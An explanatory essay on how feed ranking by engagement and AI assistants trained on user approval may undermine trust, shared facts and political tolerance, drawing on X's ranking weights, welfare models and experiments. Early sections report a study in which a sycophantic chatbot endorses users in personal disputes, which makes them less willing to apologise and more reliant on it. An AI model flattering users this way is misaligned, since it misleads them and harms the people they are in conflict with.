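# How maximising engagement or perceived helpfulness can conflict with a stable society

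## What the products maximise and what a stable society needs

Social media companies rank posts largely by how likely each user is to react to them. Developers of AI assistants train their systems partly on whether people like the answers. Researchers in computer science, psychology, economics and political theory study whether meeting these targets can undermine things a stable society needs, such as trust between strangers, a shared set of facts and a willingness to settle disputes. The concern began with news feeds and has since spread to chatbots. The evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others.

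A feed can go wrong by showing people more of what they react to without asking whether they want it. Suppose a woman stops at a post from someone on her political side ridiculing the other party's voters. She reads the thread for two minutes and adds an angry reply. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering for at least two minutes. So the next time she opens the app, a similar post appears near the top.

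The setting is more private with an assistant. A man who has fallen out with his sister over money tells a chatbot his side of the story, and it assures him that he was right. He finds this helpful and returns the following week with another problem, but he does not ring his sister. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 800 people in roughly this position. Each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend matters. They also rated the answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. The study had no neutral condition, so these figures compare endorsement with disapproval,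 and some of the difference may come from the disapproval.

### Engagement, helpfulness and how companies test for them

Engagement is how much people use a product, as measured by clicks, likes, replies, watch time, session length and return visits. Perceived helpfulness is how good an assistant's answer seems to the user at the time, as shown by ratings, choices between answers or return visits. Developers use such judgements in preference training (often called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer.

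Engagement and perceived helpfulness are both proxies, measurable things that a company optimises in place of what matters. For the individual user, what matters is closer to a considered preference, which is what the person would want on reflection rather than what they do or rate highly in the moment. There are still reasonable arguments for using the proxies. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference, and by that reasoning someone who keeps watching a video has shown that they want to watch it. Surveys also have faults, and no company can send one after every post.

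Companies choose between two versions of a product by running A/B tests. They show each version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare the groups on some measure. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change itself. This method, which drug trials also use, is sound, but the choice of measure can cause trouble. Milli and colleagues cite randomised experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a feed that put the newest posts first. A company that judged the test by time spent would keep the ranked feed, even if it made users angrier.

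Researchers usually report differences of this kind in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If people rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a shift of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, this moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A random person from the group with the higher average would outscore a random person from the other group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. No one would notice this shift in a friend. But if everybody shifts alike, the share of people more than two standard deviations from the original average in that direction grows from about 2.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 600,000 more people among 100 million users. Researchers can't tell from an average whether everybody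 shifted alike, which is one reason they can agree on an effect's size and still disagree about its importance.

The Twitter audit gives a rough idea of how large these effects usually are. Milli and colleagues collected tweets from the feeds of 806 users in February 2023 and asked the users about each one. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and better about their own side, by 0.08. Users answered tweet by tweet, so the figures measure reactions to single posts and can't show whether anyone's view of the other party had changed a week later.

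### What holds a society together

A country is stable in a minimal sense if nobody overthrows its government. Political theorists mostly want to know why a country stays stable, and they disagree about how much stability requires of citizens.

The American philosopher John Rawls asked why citizens of a free country, who disagree about religion and morals, would willingly obey laws made by people whose values they reject. One possible reason is a balance of power, in which each camp complies because it cannot win outright. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) called an arrangement that rests on self- or group-interest alone a "mere modus vivendi" and held that it cannot be stable, because it depends on a chance combination of circumstances. His alternative was an overlapping consensus. Catholics, Muslims and atheists might each support religious freedom for reasons found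 in their own outlook, and would then go on supporting it as their numbers rose or fell. Rawls described such an order as stable for the right reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes further demands of this ideal. Reasonable citizens keep to fair rules, even at some cost to themselves, if they are assured that others will too. They argue about the most fundamental questions from grounds that everyone can accept, including generally known facts and well-established science. They must also endorse the basic arrangements freely, which they cannot do if somebody manipulates them or keeps them uninformed.

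Political scientists have tried to get by with less. Adam Przeworski argued that democracy can survive on self-interest, provided that the losers of an election do better by accepting the result than by fighting it. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, gives a compact version of the model. Two parties, the rich and the poor, compete for control of the government. The rich win any given election with probability *p*. If it came to a fight they would seize power for good with probability *q*, but fighting destroys a share *α* of what there is to control. The rich prefer elections when *p* is at least (1 − *α*)*q*. The poor prefer them when 1 − *p* is at least (1 − *α*)(1 − *q*). Together these conditions give

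(1 − *α*)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*.

If the rich would win a fight eight times in ten and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, democracy holds only when the rich can expect to win between 64% and 84% of elections. If fighting destroys half the prize, the range widens to between 40% and 90%. Each side's chance of winning elections has to bear some relation to its chance of winning a fight, but the more a fight would destroy, the looser that relation can be. In practice, each party acts on the chance it believes it has. A party convinced that its opponents will rig every future election puts its own chance near zero, and democracy then fails even if the party is wrong.

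Fearon objects that in this model a coin toss would work as well as a vote. He argues that elections matter because they give citizens shared information. A ruler who takes too much has little to fear as long as each citizen sees only their own share and cannot tell whether others would join a protest. Everyone sees a cancelled or blatantly rigged election at once, so people know when to act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, likewise treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In that model, as Fearon summarises it, two social groups agree to rebel together if the sovereign violates the rights of either. Each group must take risks for the other under such a pact, which is hard to imagine if the groups detest each other.

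Rawls doubted that self-interest could keep a society stable. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, uses models of the same kind to argue that it can, because citizens who expect to benefit from democracy over a lifetime have reason to accept a defeat and to defend the rules when their own side is in power. But in both the moral and the self-interested accounts, citizens' willingness to do this depends on what they expect of everyone else.

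The political scientist Robert Putnam looked for the source of such expectations in everyday life. In *Bowling alone*, Putnam (1995) uses "social capital" to mean the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate for mutual benefit. Clubs, congregations and neighbourhoods teach people to do favours without keeping count. The *Social Capital Primer* on Putnam's website distinguishes bonding networks, which connect similar people and sustain reciprocity within the group, from bridging networks, which connect people who differ and sustain reciprocity more generally. Bystanders get some of the benefit too. For example, when neighbours keep an eye on one another's houses, a newcomer who has joined nothing may also be safer.

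These theories yield a working list of conditions that researchers can measure, at least roughly.

| Condition | Why stability depends on it | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Low hostility between groups | Each side must be willing to defend the other's rights | Affective polarisation: dislike and distrust of the other side's supporters, often on a 0 to 100 feeling scale |
| Trust | People keep to rules when they expect others to | Survey questions on whether most people can be trusted |
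| Shared facts | Citizens need common ground for argument and common signals for action | Knowledge questions; belief in false claims |
| Acceptance of democratic rules | Losers must prefer the next election to a fight | Questions on accepting defeat and on political violence |
| Willingness to repair conflicts | Cooperation has to survive the quarrels it produces | Stated readiness to apologise; what people write to the other person |
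| Independent judgement | Consent means little if someone has manipulated it | Whether people revise a mistaken view or harden in it |

Repair and independent judgement are more private than the other needs, and their link to the stability of a whole society is the most conjectural. The argument is about habits shared by many people, not one brother and sister who stop speaking, and none of these theories gives a threshold for how common those habits must be before they destabilise a society.

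A society can be stable in this sense and still disagree deeply. Rawls thought such disagreement was the normal result of free institutions, and that only oppression could unite a society around one full view of life. A stable society can also be unjust. In one of Fearon's models, the ruler keeps everything and the citizens never rebel, because each expects the others not to. People who disrupt an unjust order will often look divisive, and the *Social Capital Primer* cites the role of the black church in the American civil rights movement as an example of what social networks make possible. A rise in measured hostility is therefore a reason to look closer, but does not by itself show whether a society is getting worse.

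### Three gaps between the target and the good

A company can meet its target and still fail to meet these conditions in three ways. The first is the measurement gap, the difference between what users do or rate highly and what is good for them. Twitter's ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, but Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. Even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could make this mistake, because it records when users reply or pause for two minutes but not whether they regret it.

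Better measurement would not close the incentive gap, the difference between what earns the provider money and what is good for its users. One example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or sound judgement warrant. In the chatbot study, Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt the product and keep using it. They infer this from what participants, after one conversation, said they would do. Customers may well leave a sycophantic assistant after its advice turns out badly, and a developer who expected that would have a commercial reason to make the assistant blunter.

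An external cost is harm that falls on people who are not party to the exchange between user and provider. Here, it falls on the sister. Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants had written to the other person in their dispute. Of the participants who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The people they wrote to did not choose the chatbot, and the harm to them would remain even if the user, after long reflection, was still glad of the answer and the provider made no money from it.

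Asking people what they want deals with the measurement gap, but giving it to them may still harm other citizens. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but possibly more material that agreed with what the user already thought.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish two kinds of AI alignment by whose goals a system serves. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates and controls the system. For a feed or a chatbot, the operator is normally the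 company, and the user is one of the people affected.

They illustrate the distinction with an invented character called Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. In one version, this dismays Mark. He specified his goal too narrowly and got a side effect he did not want, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he finds out and does not change course. The system is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effects can be identical in both versions, but the remedy depends on Mark's attitude. If he is dismayed, he needs a better objective for the system. If he is indifferent, he needs a reason to care, which may have to come from social norms, a tax or a law. Both versions assume that maximising engagement increases polarisation, which remains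 an empirical question for real platforms.

The measurement gap is typically dismayed Mark's problem. The incentive gap and external costs are both indifferent Mark's, since Korinek and Balwit define an externality as any effect on others that they neither agreed to nor were compensated for, and they count consumers whom a system manipulates among the victims. It still helps to distinguish the incentive gap from external costs, because a user who gets bad advice can at least stop using the product, while a third party has no such option.

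Social alignment does not require that every such effect disappear. Most societies accept, for example, that a firm with a better product harms its rivals. The aim is a balance that society would choose, but society often has no single view. Korinek and Balwit draw on a result that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950: short of letting one person dictate, no general method turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. This leaves a partial ordering, in which people may agree that outcome A is better than both B and C but never agree on whether B is better than C. A system counts as socially aligned if it respects the comparisons that people generally agree on. Most people would probably rank a country whose losing parties concede above one where they take up arms, but they may well disagree about how heated a political argument ought to be.

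A perfectly altruistic operator who knew what society preferred would solve the problem. But Korinek and Balwit add that if the altruist is wrong about those preferences, the "supposed altruist would become a dictator". A platform that quietly re-ranked the news to suit its owners' idea of social harmony would fit that description. This risk limits what anyone should ask of the companies.

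## How ranking by engagement misreads users

When someone opens a social media app, software called a ranker picks a few dozen posts from the thousands the company could show and puts them in order. The company may want revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthy public debate. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that there is no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects any of those goals. Engagement data arrive immediately and for every post, so almost every large platform ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

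### From candidate posts to a feed

X (Twitter until July 2023) is the best-documented case. It published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, describes what happens when a user opens the app.

The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has liked before. For each candidate, a model then predicts about sixty things, such as how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

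score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ

Here *P* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is its weight. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Suppose a user follows a cousin, who has posted a holiday photo, and a commentator, who has posted a jibe at the other political party. With those weights and some invented probabilities, the sums might look like this:

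| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.093 | | 0.163 |

The jibe ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. A furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. The weights multiply forecasts of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done, so some people were wrong to conclude from the weight on reports that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would hardly affect the ranking.

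The system then adjusts some scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. Next, the system sorts the posts, keeps the top 50, removes any that fail its visibility checks and shows 35.

Small changes to the weights can reorder the feed. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. If the cousin follows the user back, the photo scores 0.168 and overtakes the jibe. Companies typically use A/B tests to set the weights, and they keep revising them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. X had also written a rule that posts fishing for replies earn no points for them, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

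Other platforms have had to replace their proxies too. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. In January 2018, Facebook's head of News Feed announced that it would favour posts that start conversations between people (Mosseri (2018), *Bringing People Closer Together*). The company also had a commercial reason for the change, since the internal documents behind CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* show that engagement had been falling. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, a like then earned a post 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment between 15 and 30. But people comment on things that annoy them as well as on their friends' news. About fourteen months after the announcement, Nieman Lab reported that articles on divisive topics had risen and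 that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, though it said such articles might have risen anyway.

### A user with two selves

People sometimes spend time on posts they would rather not see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

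Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. It treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to read or watch one item.
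- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to.

While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. Interest survives each item with probability *q*, so this wanted part of the session lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. This unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*, the value of the time. Adding the two parts together gives

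expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all this when deciding whether to open the app. If expected welfare is negative, the user doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

Let *v* be 1.5, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. With no moreishness, the user reads ten items on average, gains 0.5 from each and ends up with a welfare of 5. Suppose the company makes a series of changes that only increase the feed's moreishness. Sessions get longer and welfare falls, as the middle column below shows. The right-hand column shows what would have happened if sessions had grown by the same amount because the posts stayed interesting for longer.

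| Average session | Welfare if moreishness rose | Welfare if span rose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 5 (*p* = 0) | 5 (*q* = 0.9) |
| 11 items | 4 (*p* = 0.5) | 5.5 (*q* ≈ 0.909) |
| 14 items | 1 (*p* = 0.8) | 7 (*q* ≈ 0.929) |
| 15 items | 0 (*p* = 5/6) | 7.5 (*q* ≈ 0.933) |

If *p* rises any further, the user quits and the average session drops from 15 items to none. Engagement therefore peaks at the point where the user gets nothing from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues see a parallel in people, often among the heaviest users, who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

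Up to that point, a company that records only session length sees the same numbers in both cases. An A/B test would show that sessions had grown from ten items to fourteen, but not whether users wanted the extra four. The company could find out, for instance, by surveying users after a session, or by inserting a prompt to take a break and counting how many people leave at once. If many do, the feed is probably moreish.

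The value of an item, *v*, does not appear in the formula for session length. If every post improved so that *v* rose from 1.5 to 2, the user's welfare would double from 5 to 10, but the average session would still be ten items. In practice, better posts probably hold people's interest for longer, but a company that judges by session length counts only the extra time, not the improvement itself.

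Sessions can also grow longer and leave the user worse off without any appeal to impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap might need one short video but get a long series. If *v* falls to 1.2 and *q* rises to 0.95, with *p* at zero, the session doubles to 20 items and welfare drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

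Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping material may also be better. If *v* equals 1.5 + *p*, welfare rises from 5 to about 9.7 as *p* increases to 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items. Welfare then declines, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.93 and sessions last 24 items. A company could therefore help its users by raising engagement a little, but would undo that benefit if it kept going until engagement peaked.

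Engagement is a good proxy for user welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this case to a host refilling a salad bowl, and derive a limit on how much welfare the user can lose. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.01 of 1.5 and the best possible feed produces sessions of ten items, then choosing the most engaging feed lowers the user's welfare by less than 0.4, out of roughly 5.

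The company in this model cares only about its users' welfare, but it still misjudges what they want because it infers this from what they do. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to re-rank posts by the user's own clicks would make the same mistake. Changing the business model would therefore not be enough to correct it.

The model leaves open how moreish real feeds are. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that engagement ranking tends to favour impulse because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will rely on them. The argument is plausible, but it is based on general psychology rather than measurements of any platform.

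Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's point of view as a premise, which is also open to objection. A tired person who laughs at silly videos for half an hour and later calls it a waste of time did enjoy the half hour, and the later verdict may partly reflect how people think they ought to spend an evening. Giving the impulsive self's pleasure some weight would make the gap smaller.

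### What Twitter users said they wanted

The simplest way to look for a gap on a real platform is to ask people about the posts in their feeds. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The extension covered the page while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also requested from Twitter the ten newest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

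Across tweets of all kinds, people slightly preferred the ranker's selections to those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed, enough to move an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. The political tweets it selected also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37).

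Twitter's ranking weights may have contributed. Documentation that the company published in 2023 counted a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered as much as 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Political arguments produce many replies of both kinds. But the audit compared whole feeds, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one weight.

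Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was happier than Twitter's own and less angry, hostile and partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed, so participants seem to have wanted less hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

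This drawback might be smaller on a real platform, because the simulation drew on only about twenty tweets, about half of which had already been selected by engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more to choose from. Platforms also have options besides ranking by engagement or by raw survey answers. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side greatly reduced such hostility without giving readers more of their own side's material.

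The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook that defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement gave people more posts from their own group, while ranking by stated preference gave them fewer. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly automatically and would correct for it when they think about it, but stand by their political loyalties.

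The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats. Survey answers also fall short of considered preferences, because people give them in a few seconds and may say they don't want gossip because that sounds better.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists prefer to see people back up such answers with money or effort. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could also use it to set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override them.

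Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% of those with access set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. They were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of revealed preference, under which a person who wanted to spend less time on Instagram would just do so and have no reason to pay for a limit.

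The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made them want the apps less, as one would expect of a habit.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. A self-control problem here means using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. The estimate is more than double the 22 minutes the limits saved, because in the model every extra minute today also strengthens tomorrow's habit. It depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The researchers consider it conservative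 because they assume the limits removed all of a person's self-control problems, and most of the alternatives they tried gave larger figures.

The estimate may be too high for the general public. The participants had answered an advertisement and agreed to let researchers monitor their phones, and they were guided through setting limits that matched their own ideal as part of the surveys. Reweighting the sample to match the country's demographics raised the estimate, but cannot correct for the possibility that people who worry about their phones were more eager to join.

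*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper that revisits the experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The 31% covers everything people did in those apps, including messaging friends and browsing the web, so it does not measure the effect of ranking. A newest-first feed can also be hard to put down. The experiment predates much of the growth in short videos, which may have made the problem worse.

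The share of unwanted time also doesn't show how much users lose. In the worked example with *p* at 0.8, unwanted items make up 29% of the session and reduce the user's welfare by four-fifths. If each item were worth 3 instead of 1.5, the same 29% would reduce it by only a fifth. Allcott and colleagues' dollar estimates look more like the milder case. They put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, and cite estimates that single platforms benefit their users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore overuse an app heavily and still be better off with it than without it.

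### Would optimising for return visits help?

Rather than aim for long sessions, a company could test whether people still use its product months later. The reasoning is that people who regret the time they spend on it will stop using it. If that is right, a company willing to wait for the results does not need to ask users what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this reply some support. In this example, *v* stays at 1.5 and *q* at 0.9, but people differ in what else they could be doing, so *W* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With no moreishness, everyone opens the app and reads ten items on average. When *p* is 0.8, those who come read fourteen, but only 57% still come, so the average over the whole population falls to eight. A company that looked only at session length would think the change had worked. If it also counted the people who had stopped coming, it would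 see that something was wrong.

But the signal depends on people leaving, and many have no reason to. In this example, the welfare of someone with a *W* of 0.5 falls from 10 to 8, yet that person keeps coming back. A return visit shows only that the app was better than the alternative, so the duller the alternatives are, the worse a feed can get before anyone leaves.

Habit weakens the signal further. The model assumes that users decide afresh each time whether a visit is worthwhile, but participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were still using their apps less weeks after the payments ended. If past use drives present use, a ranker that builds a strong habit will do well on a retention test whether or not users are glad to have the habit. Participants correctly predicted the lasting effect of the payments and underestimated their future use by only about 4%. But when they learned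 of the payments three weeks ahead, they barely cut down in preparation, which suggests that they understood the habit without acting on it.

Retention is also slow to measure. A ranker makes thousands of choices for each user before it is clear whether that user will stay, and engineers cannot wait months to judge each one. In practice the company has to optimise early signs that predict retention, which brings back the problem of choosing a proxy.

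The Twitter audit offers some indirect evidence. Milli and colleagues assumed that platforms test their rankers for retention, so they predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, by 0.27, and sadder and more anxious. Of the five main predictions, only this one failed. The audit did not measure what Twitter was optimising or who later left, so a ranker built more carefully around retention might still do better.

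Even a perfect measure of retention would miss external costs, because it covers only the people who use the product.

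## What ranked feeds do to political hostility

The argument that engagement ranking damages politics combines four claims: hostile posts draw more engagement than others, ranking algorithms therefore show them to more people, those people come to dislike their political opponents more, and this dislike harms public life. Each claim could be true while the next is false. For example, a post might hold people's attention without changing their feelings, and people might dislike the other party but still accept its election wins. Researchers have tested all four claims, though rarely in the same study.

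### Does hostile content hold attention?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of hiding hostile content. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. A classifier predicted what share of human readers would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid every text with a predicted share above 0.3, which was about 7% of the posts and comments.

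An index of the group's engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hid toxic posts would probably lose some business to rivals that did not.

Nothing was hidden from the comparison group, so part of the drop might come from the other group having less to read. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided this problem in a survey experiment with 4,120 people by varying how toxic the posts were without hiding any. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts again. There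 were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but merely foul language made no difference. People seem to be curious about toxic posts whether or not they are glad to have read them.

Political hostility is a narrower category than toxicity, and the evidence on it is weaker. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts. But political posts that expressed contempt for opponents or for democratic rules drew no more engagement than milder ones. On this evidence, a ranker might spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts in general.

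People may also lose something they value when hostile posts are hidden. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts from users' feeds raised their symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. These users also felt lonelier. Hiding a similar number of posts at random did not raise symptoms of anxiety and depression in this way. Most of the hidden political posts whose side was identifiable came from the user's own side, so one possible explanation is that the filter cut people off from what their friends and allies were arguing about.

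### How ranking spreads it

In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed contained more hostile political tweets than the newest-first feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Political posts made up about 47% of the newest-first feed and 50% of the ranked feed, so ranking mostly changed whose political posts users saw.

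These comparisons show what a ranker selects on a given day, but not how its choices and users' reactions might influence each other over time. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of that feedback loop and tested it on people.

In the model, ten news articles about the same event are ranked in a list by popularity. They come from outlets that range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user clicks on one article and may then like or share it. A click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further *η* points. The most popular article goes to the top, where more people will click on it. A second setting, *λ*, controls personalisation. When *λ* is 0, everyone sees the same list. When *λ* is 1, left-leaning, centrist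 and right-leaning users get separate lists, each ranked only by that group's clicks, likes and shares.

D'Ignazi and colleagues first showed 432 Americans lists of articles in random order. People preferred articles from their own side, and an article was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it, other things being equal. About half of those with strong views liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

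That last difference gives people with strong views more influence over the ranking. Suppose *η* is 100. If 50 of 100 strong partisans like or share the article they click on, they give 100 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 points. If 35 of 100 moderates do the same, they give 3,600. If *η* were 0, each group would give 100. The partisans' favourites rise up the list, moderates on the same side click on them more because they are ranked higher, and those clicks push the articles higher still.

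In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as participants clicked. Some lists were based only on clicks and were the same for everyone (*η* = 0, *λ* = 0), while others were fully personalised and gave heavy weight to likes and shares (*η* = 100, *λ* = 1). With the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning users clicked on strongly partisan articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist news 15% to 20% less often. In the right-leaning group's lists, strongly right-wing articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly.

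The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, each made clicks more partisan, but personalisation had the stronger effect. One like also counted as much as a hundred clicks, and there were only three lists for each combination of topic and settings. Real feeds mix politics with other posts and predict each user's reactions separately, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for any platform. A strongly partisan article is not necessarily hostile, and the researchers did not measure whether reading the articles changed anyone's views.

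### Does exposure change how people feel about opponents?

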